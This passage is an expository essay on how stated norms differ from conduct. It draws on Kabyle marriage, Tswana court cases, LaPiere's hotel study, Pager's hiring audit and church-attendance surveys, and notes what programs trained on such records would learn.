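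The ideal marriage, between cousins, was also the cheapest. A bride who married within the household might bring three dresses, two scarves and a few other things, and her family could hold the wedding on a religious feast day, when it would have killed a sheep anyway. For a grand match between distant families in 1936, the organiser spent all his cash and the value of one of his best fields, and slaughtered two oxen, a calf and six sheep. Poor families could therefore marry cousins to each other out of necessity and be praised as if they had done so on principle. A cousin marriage could also be a sacrifice for the groom. If nobody had asked to marry a man's daughter, perhaps because she was ill or lame, his brother's son might have to marry her, and people called such a husband a veil over shame. Sometimes a young man ran away to avoid the marriage, with his parents' connivance, because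 that was the only excuse his uncle could accept.

Bourdieu's best evidence that families did not simply do what suited them and cite the rule afterward is the awrith, or "heir", a man who moved into his wife's family home because her father had no sons. A wife was supposed to join her husband, so people said that such a man was "playing the bride". Bourdieu's informants all assured him that the arrangement existed only in other areas. He thought that almost every family had an awrith, whom it called an associate or an adopted son.

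One prestigious family went to great lengths to disguise its breach of the rule. It had the new son-in-law spend a few months with his own relatives before he moved in. Then it made him the miller, which kept him out of the house, and sent his meals to the mill. Later the heads of the family suggested that he find work elsewhere, so that they could keep his earnings without the embarrassment of his presence. The family broke the rule, but the rule still affected how they treated him. If it had been only words, they could have called him an adopted son and had him eat with them.

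### The headman's gift and the red ox

Marriage negotiations are mostly private, and Bourdieu often had to infer the participants' aims. Lawsuits show more directly how people use rules, because the parties argue in front of others. John Comaroff, an anthropologist, and Simon Roberts, a lawyer, studied court records and hearings between 1968 and 1975 in two groups of Tswana, a people of Botswana and the neighbouring part of South Africa. A Tswana chief or headman hears cases in an assembly called a kgotla. The norms people cite there, mekgwa le melao, range from table manners to rules they take extremely seriously, and most Tswana see no need to sort them into categories.

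In *Rules and Processes* (1981), Comaroff and Roberts recount a 1969 case in which a headman at Mafikeng, on the South African side of the border, allocated a man some land and asked for a gift in return. The man complained to the chief. Both sides agreed about what had happened, and each relied on a norm that the other accepted.

The headman argued that the gift was tribute, because the norm allowed powerful headmen to receive tribute from the people under them and the complainant was one of his people. The complainant cited the norm that every citizen is entitled to as much land as he needs. He argued that he owed nothing for land he was entitled to, so a headman who demanded something in exchange was trying to sell it. No existing norm covered gifts for land, and no accepted practice settled the matter. The chief said that chiefs and headmen should not sell land like this because it did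 not serve the people, and he fined the headman.

A complete list of Tswana norms would have included both premises but not shown which side would win. As with mother-right and father-love in the Trobriands, people could hold both norms without trouble until somebody had a reason to invoke one against the other.

In a longer case, the parties disagreed about what the dispute was. Mogorosi had given a woman named Mmatlhong a large red ox for a field that nobody could remember anyone ploughing. His kinsman Leoke used a pan on the field, a hollow where people could draw water all year. When Mogorosi stopped Leoke's children from cutting branches there, the two men exchanged obscene insults and Mogorosi threatened to beat Leoke. Their wives came to blows, and the two households began impounding each other's goats.

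Mogorosi described all this to the local headman as a dispute over property. He said who had sold him the field, what he had paid and who had been there when he received it, and he blamed the quarrel on Leoke's trespass. Leoke described Mogorosi as a violent neighbour and asked whether it was proper for a man to threaten to attack him wherever they met. The headman awarded Mogorosi the field and the pan, ordered four strokes for Leoke and two for Mogorosi because of the insults, and fined Leoke over the goats.

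Leoke appealed to the chief, who ignored his complaint about violence. Mogorosi persuaded the chief to judge the case as a question of property, but the chief then decided that question against him. Under Tswana law, the chief said, people could sell a field but not a plot of land, because land belonged to the chief. Neither man had stated this rule, although Leoke had pointed out that the plot had never been ploughed. Mmatlhong had to give back the ox and Leoke could use the pan, though the headman's penalties against him stood.

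Comaroff and Roberts noticed that people in such hearings rarely stated a norm outright. A complainant told his story in an order that made the relevant norm obvious. The defendant usually stated a norm only if he wanted to change the subject, as Leoke did. In another case, an old man asked the chief to make his son Namayapela take his share of the family cattle and leave. Father and son both assumed that sons should respect their fathers, and neither mentioned it. They argued about facts, such as what Namayapela had meant to do with a hammer and chisel one evening. Most judgments also contained no explicit norm. Someone who searched the transcripts for stated norms would therefore find mainly the ones people were disputing and miss many that they took for granted.

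A litigant had to convince an audience, so he could not make a norm mean whatever he liked. According to *A case of inheritance*, a later study of Botswana's customary courts, members of the court used to give their views in turn before the judge decided, and most scholars of Tswana society agree that chiefs' judgments responded to these opinions. Procedure may have differed elsewhere, since *Principles of Tswana Customary Law*, a review of the book, repeats the book's warning that other Tswana groups may not share the features it describes.

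Even chiefs needed agreement to change a rule. Linchwe II, who became chief of the Kgatla in Botswana in 1963, stopped giving eldest sons the largest share of the property their fathers had not distributed before they died. The eldest was supposed to use the extra cattle to look after the family, but Linchwe said that eldest sons now used up the cattle on themselves, so he divided the property equally. Many Kgatla replied that his judgments would cause the selfishness he claimed already existed. The new rule took hold, although some people still objected. A less popular chief, Kebalepile, announced three new laws at Mafikeng in 1969, but nobody enforced them. When asked about these laws in 1975, Comaroff and Roberts's informants denied that they had ever existed.

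### The case for studying the rule

A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, the British anthropologist most closely associated with structural-functionalism, would have thought much of this irrelevant. Scholars of his school asked how a society's institutions fit together and keep it going. For that purpose, the rules mattered more than individual departures from them. Radcliffe-Brown defined law as control through the organised force of a political society, and accepted that some societies therefore had no law. Isaac Schapera's *A Handbook of Tswana Law and Custom* (1938), an example of this focus on rules, sets out the norms in orderly categories, as though courts decided cases simply by applying them.

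Comaroff and Roberts could not reconcile this rule-centred view with what they saw. The norms sometimes contradicted one another without troubling anybody, and judgments were extremely difficult to predict from them.

It is better at explaining what makes the disputes possible. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whom Bourdieu discusses at length, made a similar argument about language. If a language were nothing more than speech, every mistake would change it, so nobody could make one. We recognise an error only because the rule still holds after someone breaks it. The family that hid its son-in-law at the mill recognised an error in this sense, and so did the informants who said that such men existed only in other places. People must also share rules before they can use them as resources. Mogorosi could not have argued from his purchase of the field if the assembly had not believed in ownership.

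The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss defended the rule in another way. Writing about societies that recommend marriage with the mother's brother's daughter, he argued that a rule can be prescriptive even if people seldom follow it, as long as awareness of the rule influences choices slightly and makes the recommended marriage more common than it would be if people married at random. The sums above suggest that the Kabyle might pass this test, but passing would not show that the rule was the reason. Parallel cousins lived nearby, their fathers knew each other, and the wedding was cheap. Those advantages could raise the rate above chance even in a society with no preference for such marriages.

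Critics of Malinowski's approach have a good objection. Ian Hamnett complained that the Trobriander had suddenly changed from a slave of custom into a calculator of costs and benefits, and that the second stereotype was hardly more plausible than the first. If rules never constrain anyone, it is hard to see why people keep so many of them. A version of this objection applies to Bourdieu. He counts prestige and respect among the profits that people pursue, so his theory is confirmed whether a man marries his cousin out of conviction or for his neighbours' good opinion, and it is hard to imagine a marriage that would count against it.

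Comaroff and Roberts are more moderate. They say it is simply untrue that Tswana behaviour is never governed by rules, and they report that Tswana themselves see their society both as orderly and as full of rivals who bend the rules to their advantage. Their evidence also comes from disputes. A headman who allocated land without asking for anything would have given nobody a reason to go to the chief, so court cases cannot be used to count how many headmen did that. The resource view explains very well how people use norms in a dispute, but there is much less evidence that they treat norms this way in everyday life.

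### What a learner would miss

A foreign student or computer program that knew only the Kabyle rule would predict that men marry their father's brother's daughter, and in Aghbala that prediction would be wrong about 96% of the time. The learner would also not know that the same marriage could be an honour for one family and a burden for another. Talking more with informants might not help, because Bourdieu found that they dwelt on remarkable marriages, such as those between cousins or between the leading families of two tribes, and said almost nothing about ordinary ones. Yet in Aghbala about 65% of the marriages were with families, near or far, with whom the groom's family already had ties. People did not think these worth describing because they had always married like that. A program that learned about Kabyle marriage from tales and proverbs would miss these ordinary marriages too.

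A learner given only the marriage counts would predict most matches fairly well. It would learn that parallel cousins rarely married, but not that anyone admired such marriages. It could not distinguish the nephew who took his uncle's unwanted daughter from the nephew whose family was proud of the match. It also could not explain why people traced Zoubir's marriage by the longer route, or why a miller ate his meals alone.

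Combining the two records would still leave out when people cited the rule, to whom, and what they gained by it. The learner might compare the rule with the 4% and conclude that the Kabyle were hypocrites, or that the preference was a relic. It would then give poor advice to a man whose elder brother had just asked for the man's daughter to marry his son. It could correctly tell him that very few people make such marriages, but not that Kabyle considered it almost unthinkable to refuse such a request.

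## Hotels, employers and racial discrimination in the United States

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere found American hotel and restaurant keepers who discriminated less in practice than in their stated policies. They served a Chinese couple who were travelling with him, but about six months later nearly all those who answered his letter wrote that they would not accept Chinese guests.

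LaPiere had already tried to check what people said about race. In the late 1920s he asked people in France and England whether they would let a Black person live in their home, and the French were much more likely to say yes. He then looked at hotel policies, assuming that a hotel would not risk offending most of its customers. More English than French hotels excluded non-white guests, which agreed with the answers he had been given. But a policy is also something people say, as the university lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour* point out, so he still had not compared what people said with what they did.

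### One refusal in 251 visits

Between 1930 and 1932 LaPiere drove across the United States with a young Chinese couple. American law restricted Chinese immigration, and many states barred Chinese residents from owning land or marrying white people. In *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) he recalled being nervous when they first approached a hotel clerk, at the best hotel in a small town known for its hostility to Asians. The clerk gave them rooms. Two months later LaPiere phoned the same hotel to ask if it would take "an important Chinese gentleman", and was told no.

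After that, LaPiere kept a record. The three of them stopped at 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and ate at 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one place, a "rather inferior auto-camp", turned them away. He thought they got better service than ordinary customers in 72 of the restaurants, but he was the only judge of that and may have mistaken waiters' curiosity for attentiveness. He did not tell the couple about the study, so they could not change their behavior to suit his expectations, though critics have since objected to the secrecy on ethical grounds.

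About six months after each visit, he sent the owners a questionnaire that asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 who replied, 118 (92%) said no and 9 were unsure. The only yes came from a woman who ran a small auto-camp. She enclosed a letter about the nice Chinese gentleman and his wife who had stayed with her the summer before.

LaPiere visited the hotels before he wrote to them, so the owners who answered "no" were describing businesses that had served Chinese guests a few months earlier. Some retellings reverse the order, so that owners announce a policy and their staff then lack the nerve to enforce it. The visit itself might have put owners off, perhaps because other customers complained. LaPiere could check this because he had also sent the questionnaire to places the couple never visited. Of 128 replies from those places,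 113 were no, 14 were unsure and 1 was yes. The difference between these 113 "no" replies and the 118 from places the couple had visited could easily be due to chance.

Nearly half of the owners did not reply. Even if all 122 of them had said yes, 47% of the places that had served the couple (118 of 250) would still have said they did not accept Chinese guests.

### Objections to the comparison

A clerk or waiter usually dealt with the couple, while a manager or owner probably answered the letter. LaPiere may therefore not have shown that anyone contradicted himself, and nobody can now match the replies to the staff who served the couple. This is a good objection to a study of individual minds, but it matters less to a Chinese traveller, who would have concluded from the owners' replies that he had almost nowhere to sleep.

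LaPiere's own presence may have helped, since staff might have hesitated to turn away a white professor's friends. But the couple were served 31 times without him. If one in ten places refused couples like them, 31 acceptances in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. The 31 places were not a random sample, and a clerk could have seen LaPiere outside with the luggage, but the acceptances are still hard to reconcile with a refusal rate near 92%.

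The wording of the letter is a more serious problem. Owners were asked about "members of the Chinese race" and probably imagined people unlike the couple, who were young, well dressed and charming, spoke English without an accent and were, in LaPiere's phrase, "skillful smilers". In 1970 the psychologist Icek Ajzen and his colleagues wrote out a question that would have matched what the clerks saw. It included the couple's clothes, manners and money, as well as the educated white man beside them.

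Later research shows how much this kind of mismatch can matter. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) compared married women's attitudes with their use of the contraceptive pill over the next two years. Their attitude to birth control in general hardly predicted it, with a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their attitude to using the pill in the next two years predicted it much better, at 0.57. A more specific letter would probably have brought LaPiere more acceptances too, though perhaps not many if the hotel that refused "an important Chinese gentleman" by phone was typical.

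Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that people have misread LaPiere's study as evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. By that definition, the hotel keepers' true attitude was whatever they tended to do when a Chinese couple arrived, and the gap was between that attitude and what the questionnaire measured. LaPiere warned that a questionnaire could secure only "a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation". Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further and says that we infer attitudes only from behaviour.

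This seems right as a reading of LaPiere. But if attitudes are tendencies to act, no study could ever find people acting against their attitudes in any lasting way, and the replies still need explaining. The 118 owners were stating a norm, that a respectable place did not take Chinese guests, and their replies are decent evidence that many people in the trade accepted it.

Racial exclusion also happened in practice. According to the Society for Commercial Archeology, which studies roadside buildings, one motel owner told a trade journal in 1939 that he had a "strict rule" against Black, Japanese and Chinese guests. The sociologist Charles S. Johnson reported in 1943 that no Southern hotel with white customers accommodated Black guests. The editor of *Tourist Court Journal* thought Black travellers could find a room easily enough, but a Black writer named Smith had called it "a gigantic task"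 in a small town. The editor underestimated exclusion, whereas a reader who trusted LaPiere's letters would overestimate it in the same industry at about the same time.

Clerks may have accepted the Chinese couple in LaPiere's study partly because refusing two polite people at the desk risked a scene and lost a sale, whereas an owner could refuse by letter for the price of a stamp. This can't be the whole explanation, because Southern hotels turned Black customers away in person and lost those sales too. A Southern hotel keeper who admitted a Black guest could expect trouble from his white customers and often from the law. LaPiere's clerks apparently expected no such trouble over a Chinese couple.

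### Employers in Milwaukee

*The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) calls the experiment impossible to replicate today. One obvious reason is that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for American hotels to refuse guests because of their race, so an owner who wrote "no" would now be admitting to an offence. The same law banned racial discrimination in hiring, so the employers whom the sociologist Devah Pager studied in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in the early 2000s had good reason to give the tolerant answer.

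In *The mark of a criminal record*, Pager used an audit, a method in which researchers send out applicants who differ only in the trait being tested. From the city's Sunday newspaper and a state website, she chose entry-level jobs that required no experience and no education beyond high school. A pair of white men applied to 150 employers and a pair of Black men to 200 others. The men were college students with invented résumés. In each pair, one man, chosen at random, presented himself as having a felony drug conviction. Pager counted how many employers called each man back to offer an interview or a job.

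| Applicants | Callbacks without a criminal record | Callbacks with a criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 17% |
| Black | 14% | 5% |

A criminal record halved a white man's chances of a callback and cut a Black man's by nearly two thirds, although Wisconsin law restricted discrimination against people with records. A white man just out of prison did at least as well as a Black man who had never been to prison. Pager (2009) reports a similar result from New York, where Black and Latino applicants with no criminal record did no better than white applicants just released from prison.

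Several months after the Milwaukee audit, interviewers telephoned the same 350 employers, and 177 completed the survey. The interviewers described a 23-year-old named Chad, who had good references and got on well with people. He had served 12 months in prison for a drug felony and been released the month before. Each employer heard that Chad was the same race, white or Black, as the testers they had met. The employers then said how likely they would be to hire him for an entry-level job.

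Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared the two sets of results in *Walking the Talk?* (2005). About 62% of the employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire Chad. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, his race made no difference to their answers, though callbacks for real applicants with records had differed between races by a factor of more than three.

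Employers' stated willingness to hire also did not predict which of them called back. Pager and Quillian could match 156 employers' answers to their conduct. Their figures work out to 7 of the 96 employers who said they would probably hire Chad (7.3%) having called back the applicant with a criminal record, compared with 4 of the 60 who said they probably would not (6.7%), a correlation of 0.012.

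These numbers are very small. If two of the callbacks had come from willing employers instead of unwilling ones, the rates would have been 9.4% and 3.3%, and employers who said yes would have been nearly three times as likely to call. The study could easily have missed a strong link between words and conduct. Brauer, Day and Hammond calculate in *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All?* that a study of this size would detect such a link, if one existed, between 22% and 66% of the time, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers.

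Brauer and colleagues also tried other groupings. Pager and Quillian had counted employers who answered "somewhat likely" as willing, but an employer may say that to be agreeable, and perhaps only "very likely" shows much willingness. With the original grouping, the probability that willing employers called applicants back more often than other employers did was only 52%. With three other groupings, it was between 76% and 81%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that employers who say "very likely" probably do call such applicants more often, but that this is far from certain. Other writers have used the original result as a general argument against surveys, but 11 callbacks are too few to support that.

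The small sample does not explain the gap between the 62% of employers who said they were willing and the 7% of matched employers who called. But the comparison is also unfair to the employers, because the survey asked about Chad alone. The tester with a record always competed against a similar man without one, as well as any real applicants. Even white testers with clean records heard from only about a third of employers. An employer could be sincerely willing to hire a former prisoner and still prefer another applicant.

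The racial difference is harder to explain away. Each tester with a record competed against a man of his own race with a clean one, yet the white testers with records got more than three times as many callbacks as the Black testers with records. From the survey alone, we would have expected the two to do equally well. The employers need not have been lying, since each was asked about either a white or a Black applicant named Chad and never had to compare the two. But Pager had good grounds for writing in her dissertation that such self-reports "vastly understate the barriers" facing Black applicants and former prisoners.

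### Why no fixed correction works

No single correction would convert what people said about discrimination into what they did in both LaPiere's and Pager's studies, in the way that a pollster might subtract a few points from reported voting to allow for exaggeration. Less than 1% of LaPiere's respondents said they would accept Chinese guests, but more than 99% of the places he visited had accepted two Chinese guests, so he would have had to add about 99 percentage points to the answers. For the matched employers in Milwaukee, the same calculation would subtract about 55 points. Multiplying would also fail, because the factor would have to be more than 100 for the hotels and about a ninth for the employers.

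The direction of the error makes some sense in hindsight. In both studies, people gave the answer that was respectable in their time and trade, which was exclusion for the hotel owners and a second chance for the employers. The most common conduct in both was also the easiest. Refusing a guest face to face is unpleasant for a clerk, but an employer can refuse an applicant by not picking up the phone. This explanation is a guess, because it rests on only two studies, which were seventy years apart and differ in many other ways. Even if it is right, it explains only the direction of the error, and finding the size still requires observing what people do.

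Pager cites research by Philip Moss and Chris Tilly, who found that firms whose managers complained about Black workers' motivation were actually more likely to hire Black men. Perhaps managers who employed more Black men had more occasion to complain about them. A researcher who used these complaints to identify firms that discriminated in hiring would have picked some of the wrong ones.

### Myrdal's American Creed

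The work of the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal suggests that employers' talk of equal treatment has some value, despite the findings of the Milwaukee study. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, brought Myrdal to the United States to study the position of Black Americans. He published the results as *An American Dilemma* in 1944, when segregation was still law across the South.

Myrdal argued that Americans of every region and colour shared an "American Creed", a belief in the dignity of the individual, the basic equality of all people, and everyone's right to freedom, justice and a fair opportunity. They had learned it at school and in church, and it was set out in the Declaration of Independence. White Americans broke it daily in their treatment of Black Americans. Myrdal thought that they sincerely believed in the Creed but also held narrower values, about jobs, neighbourhoods,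 marriage and their standing with other white people, and that the two sets of values conflicted within the same person.

A survey could easily miss this conflict. Myrdal complained that studies of racial attitudes had so far added nothing significant to common sense. He thought every opinion contains both a belief about how the world is, which can be true or false, and a valuation, an idea of how the world ought to be, and he proposed separating the two. For example, a white carpenter might say that Black men should not join his union because they cannot learn the trade. His opinion combines a false belief about their ability with a wish to keep them out.

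On Myrdal's account, the carpenter needs the false belief because he accepts the Creed. If he did not think people deserved a fair chance, he could just say that he wanted the work for himself. His excuse is therefore evidence that he takes the ideal somewhat seriously, much as the Kabyle family showed that it took the rule about husbands seriously by sending its son-in-law's meals to the mill. The inference is uncertain, because people who have never believed in equality also call those they exploit inferior, and the carpenter may simply have believed what his father told him.

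Some of Myrdal's critics thought he had treated racism too much as a problem of conscience. The sociologist Oliver Cromwell Cox argued in 1948 that it came from the exploitation of Black labour, and that moral appeals would not make it unprofitable. The political scientist Rogers Smith argued in 1993 that racial hierarchy was an American tradition with its own ideals and respectable defenders, not merely a failure to live up to the Creed. LaPiere's letters support Smith, because the owners who wrote "no" treated excluding Chinese guests as part of ideal culture and did not try to hide it.

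Myrdal could reply that the two ideals did not have equal authority. Defenders of segregation felt obliged to show that it was compatible with equality, which is why the legal doctrine was "separate but equal". By the 1940s few Americans felt a similar need to show that the Declaration of Independence was compatible with segregation. Because people justified segregation by appealing to equality, the ideal of equality had an authority that did not depend on how often they followed it. I think this is his strongest point, because it relies on how Americans argued in public rather than on guesses about their consciences.

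Reformers appealed to the ideal of equality. In 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. told a crowd in Washington that the founders had signed a "promissory note" to every American, and that the country had defaulted on it where Black citizens were concerned. King could make this argument because the ideal still had authority even though white Americans had been breaking it since 1776, just as a debt is still owed after a default. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year, though it also took marches, boycotts and many arrests. The marchers could accuse the country of breaking its own standards, as Bagido'u had appealed to a stated norm when he told his uncle's son to leave Omarakana.

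A bad ideal can still have this kind of authority. Hotel clerks broke the rule against Chinese guests nearly every time LaPiere's friends appeared, and an owner who walked in could presumably have cited the rule to reprimand the clerks. A rule is a norm if people accept it as grounds for criticism, but showing that it is a good norm takes a separate argument.

### Copying the employers

Suppose a company trains a program on the Milwaukee callbacks to decide which applicants to interview. The more accurately the program learns, the more closely its scores will follow the table above. It will rate a white man with a felony slightly above a Black man with no record, across thousands of applications at once. Deleting race from the data may not help, because the program can get much the same information from names and addresses. The callbacks contain no sign that the employers would have been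 embarrassed by the totals.

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program written to reproduce its selectors' past decisions, and its decisions matched theirs more than 90% of the time. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality later found that the program had been marking down women and applicants with non-European names. It had copied this bias from the staff.

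Neither what people say nor records of what they do, such as callbacks or clicks, are always the better source for training a program. A program trained on the Milwaukee employers' survey answers would treat otherwise identical Black and white applicants alike. It would predict the employers' conduct poorly, but it would be a much better guide to what the law and their own stated standards required. In LaPiere's study, however, a booking program trained on the hotel owners' letters would have turned away nearly every Chinese guest, while one trained on the clerks' conduct would have given them rooms.

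Developers therefore cannot avoid discrimination by always choosing the same kind of record. They must first decide that race should not count, then check the program against that standard, as Pager checked the employers, by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in race. A company with a published equal-opportunity policy has already stated the standard, and an applicant can hold the company to it even if nobody there meant it.

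## How well people report their own behaviour

The Milwaukee employers were guessing how they would treat an applicant they had not met. People also make mistakes when they describe what they have already done, even though this should be easier. In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984) reviewed the studies they knew of in which researchers had checked such descriptions against records or direct observation. They concluded that, on average, about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way.

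Three of the four authors had run seven of these tests themselves. One test studied deaf people around Washington, D.C., who typed messages to each other over the phone on teletypes. They ranked the other members of their group by how often they were in touch, and 25 of them then logged their machines' output for three weeks. The person they had contacted most was among the top four names on their list only 52% of the time. Other tests used amateur radio operators, office workers, a student fraternity and an early email network on which a computer recorded every message. Radio operators usually kept written records of their contacts but were no more accurate than anyone else. Asking people whom they liked produced about the same answers as asking whom they talked to, so some people asked whom they talked to may have answered the easier question of whom they liked.

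Other researchers in the review had official records to compare with.

| What people reported | How accurate they were |
|---|---|
| Sick leave over four and a half months, by British government employees | 94% of those who had taken none were right, and 32% of those who had taken some |
| Voting in the 1976 US presidential election | 2% of voters denied having voted, and 29% of people who had neither registered nor voted said they had voted |
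| Signing a petition in Idaho just over a year earlier | 56% of the signers said they had signed |
| Visits to a clinic for a chronic condition, at least four months earlier | 84% of visits went unreported, or 66% if the interviewer used a checklist |

"About half" is an average over very different tasks, and it makes some of these reports look less accurate than they were. Of the 2,153 people in the voting study's two groups, 89% answered the question about voting correctly. But nearly all the errors came from people who said they had voted when they hadn't, so a survey of the two groups would have put turnout at 75% when it was 66%.

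Errors do not always flatter the person who makes them. The employees probably just forgot their sick leave. The linguist Nancy Dorian, who had spent years among Scottish Gaelic speakers, found that they could overstate or understate their use of the language depending on the question. They claimed to speak Gaelic with their spouses and children far more than they did, but when she asked what they talked about in Gaelic, people she had heard discussing local affairs in it said they never did.

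### Remembering what usually happens

Some errors in recall lean toward what usually happens. Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, tested this with a series of academic talks. They knew who had attended each talk and asked people to recall who had been at a particular one. Informants tended to name regulars who had missed it and to leave out occasional visitors who had come. Freeman and colleagues had predicted these errors from psychological research on how people organise memories. We remember roughly how such occasions go and use that to fill in details we don't remember.

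Suppose Ann attended the first nine of ten talks and Ben attended only the tenth. An informant who says that Ann was at the tenth talk and Ben was not is wrong about both. But the informant's answer is a better guide to who will attend the next talk than a correct attendance sheet from the tenth, which lists Ben and not Ann.

In a simple model, an informant has probability m of remembering whether someone came to a talk. Otherwise, the informant answers yes with probability p, the share of talks that person usually attends.

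P(yes, if the person came) = m + (1 − m)p

P(yes, if the person stayed away) = (1 − m)p

For example, Ann might attend 90% of the events in a series and Ben 10%, but Ann missed one event that Ben attended. If 30% of informants remember that event and the rest answer from the usual pattern, 63% will say that Ann was there (0.7 × 0.9) and 37% will say that Ben was (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). Most informants are wrong about each person, but their combined answers correctly indicate that Ann attends more often over the series as a whole. Similarly, if a villager wrongly tells an anthropologist that a nephew led last month's funeral, because nephews normally do, the answer is still good evidence of the custom.

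Informants' mistakes are a guide to what people usually do only if that is what informants fall back on. They may instead fall back on what people should do, and Bernard and colleagues use the phrase "cultural norms" for both. One of them, David Kronenfeld, and a colleague named Armstrong asked people who had recently heard a talk in an unfamiliar room what colour the chalkboard was. It was blue, but most people said green, the colour of every other chalkboard on campus. Approval can hardly have mattered to that answer. Frank Cancian's work in Zinacantán, a Maya community in southern Mexico, is harder to interpret. When people there misreported which religious offices other men had held, their mistakes tended toward the norm. Since the offices brought prestige, an informant could have been describing either the usual career or the respectable one.

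Kronenfeld and Armstrong then kept pressing everyone on whether they were sure about the chalkboard. The people who had said blue held firm, and most of those who had said green quickly gave in. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the answer people stick to more firmly under pressure is more likely to be true. This seems reasonable for chalkboards, but people can also stick firmly to a false answer to protect their reputation.

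Informants can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In another experiment, people leaving restaurants agreed more about what the waiters wore than about what the waitresses wore, although none of the restaurants had waiters.

This matters for a method that Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed for finding the right answers to a set of questions when the researcher does not know them. In the true-or-false version, the first informant knows a fraction D₁ of the answers and guesses the rest, and the second knows a fraction D₂. They will give the same answer with probability

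D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

From how often two people agree, the researcher can calculate D₁D₂, the product of the shares of answers each knows. Three informants give three such products, which are enough to calculate how much each person knows. If the products are 0.72 for the first and second informants, 0.45 for the first and third, and 0.40 for the second and third, the first knows √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40), or 90%, of the answers. The researcher can then give more weight to the best-informed people.

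The calculation assumes that people who don't know the answer guess independently. In the restaurants they all guessed from the same idea of a waiter, so their answers about uniforms would have been counted as correct even though nobody wore those uniforms. The method is much safer for questions about custom, where the researcher wants to learn the shared idea itself.

### Church attendance in the United States

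For decades, about 40% of Americans told pollsters that they had been to church or synagogue in the past seven days. Hadaway and Marler worked with the sociologist Mark Chaves to compare such answers with headcounts, as they describe in *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?* (1998). They found that about 20% of Protestants in one Ohio county and 28% of Catholics in 18 dioceses attended in a given week, roughly half of what people claimed. Chaves and Cavendish (1994), in *More Evidence on U.S. Catholic Church Attendance*, extended the Catholic count to 48 dioceses and got 26.7%. Hadaway and Marler also went back to the Ohio county and counted attendance at 38 masses themselves. They counted 24% of local Catholics, whereas 51% of the Catholics in a local poll said they had been to church.

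Fewer than 2% of respondents had counted weddings, choir practice or, in one case, mowing the church lawn as attendance. To find a better explanation, the researchers compared individual members' answers with their attendance on a specific Sunday at a large evangelical church in the South. For *Testing the attendance gap in a conservative church*, Marler and Hadaway (1999) polled members in the week after the service. Most of those who falsely said they had attended also said they normally went every week. People who normally went once a month or less admitted they had stayed away.

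A staff member of the National Council of Churches, herself an active churchgoer, told Hadaway and Marler that she would tell a pollster she had attended church that week even if she had not. She would not consider this a lie, because a "no" would count her among people who don't go to church. Like the informant who places Ann at the last talk, she would misreport one occasion in a way that roughly reflects usual attendance.

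People's idea of what is normal can become outdated. Mass attendance in the Archdiocese of San Francisco fell from 205,000 in 1961 to 107,000 about 35 years later, but surveys in 1972 and 1996 found that the Catholic population and the share of Catholics who said they attended were both stable. Linton thought ideals lag behind changes in behaviour, and people's descriptions of themselves seem to lag too.

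Other explanations account for part of the gap. The sociologist Robert Woodberry argued that polls include too many regular churchgoers because they are easier to reach at home and more willing to answer questions. His own estimate of national attendance was still only about 29%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing*. Some people also seem to change their answers when speaking to an interviewer. In a survey that Christianity Today (2014) reported, 17% of white evangelicals admitted online that they rarely went to church, but only 9% admitted it to a live interviewer on the phone. Among Catholics and white mainline Protestants, the difference was 17 or 18 percentage points.

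Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used location data from about 2.1 million phones instead of headcounts. For 47 weeks in 2019 and early 2020, he counted visits to places of worship on each religion's main day of worship. He defined weekly attendance as a visit in at least 36 of those weeks. Only 5% of phones met that threshold, while 22% of Americans say in surveys that they attend weekly. For monthly attendance, the figures were 21% in the phone data and 30% in surveys. However, 73% of phones were recorded at a place of worship at least once, while only 46% of people say they attend at least once a year, partly because survey respondents were told to leave out weddings and funerals, which could not be excluded from the phone data.

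The demographer Lyman Stone objected that people leave their phones at home and that coverage inside churches may be poor. Devin Pope replied in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024) with a survey of about 5,000 people, in which 87% of regular attenders said they always or almost always took their phones. His phone data had also predicted average attendance at baseball games almost exactly, though it underestimated attendance at professional basketball games by about 30%.

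The 5% figure for weekly attendance is especially sensitive to missed visits. Someone who went to church 42 times but left the phone at home one time in five would be recorded in only about 34 weeks and not be counted as a weekly attender. Pope's estimate for a typical week, 45 million people or about 14% of the population, has no such cutoff, so it omits only the visits that the phones missed. It is also fairly close to the 19% who attended on a typical Sunday in 2019 according to a government time-use survey, which asks people to account for the previous day.

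When Pope counted visits on any day of the week, the share of people who attended weekly rose to 9%. He thinks this is too high because it includes parents dropping children off at church preschools, but it is still less than half the share who say they attend weekly.

The exaggeration may also differ between churches. Survey answers imply about five times as many weekly attenders among Catholics as among Latter-day Saints, but Pope's phone data show slightly more among Latter-day Saints. His main count left out Saturdays, so it missed Catholics who went to Mass on Saturday evening instead of Sunday. If much of the difference in exaggeration remains after allowing for this, surveys cannot be trusted even to show which church has more weekly attenders.

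### Answers that matched conduct

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let voters decide by secret ballot whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's attributes, such as origin, education and years in Switzerland. For *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto asked a sample from the same population to judge invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes. They then compared each attribute's effect on the survey answers with its effect on the votes.

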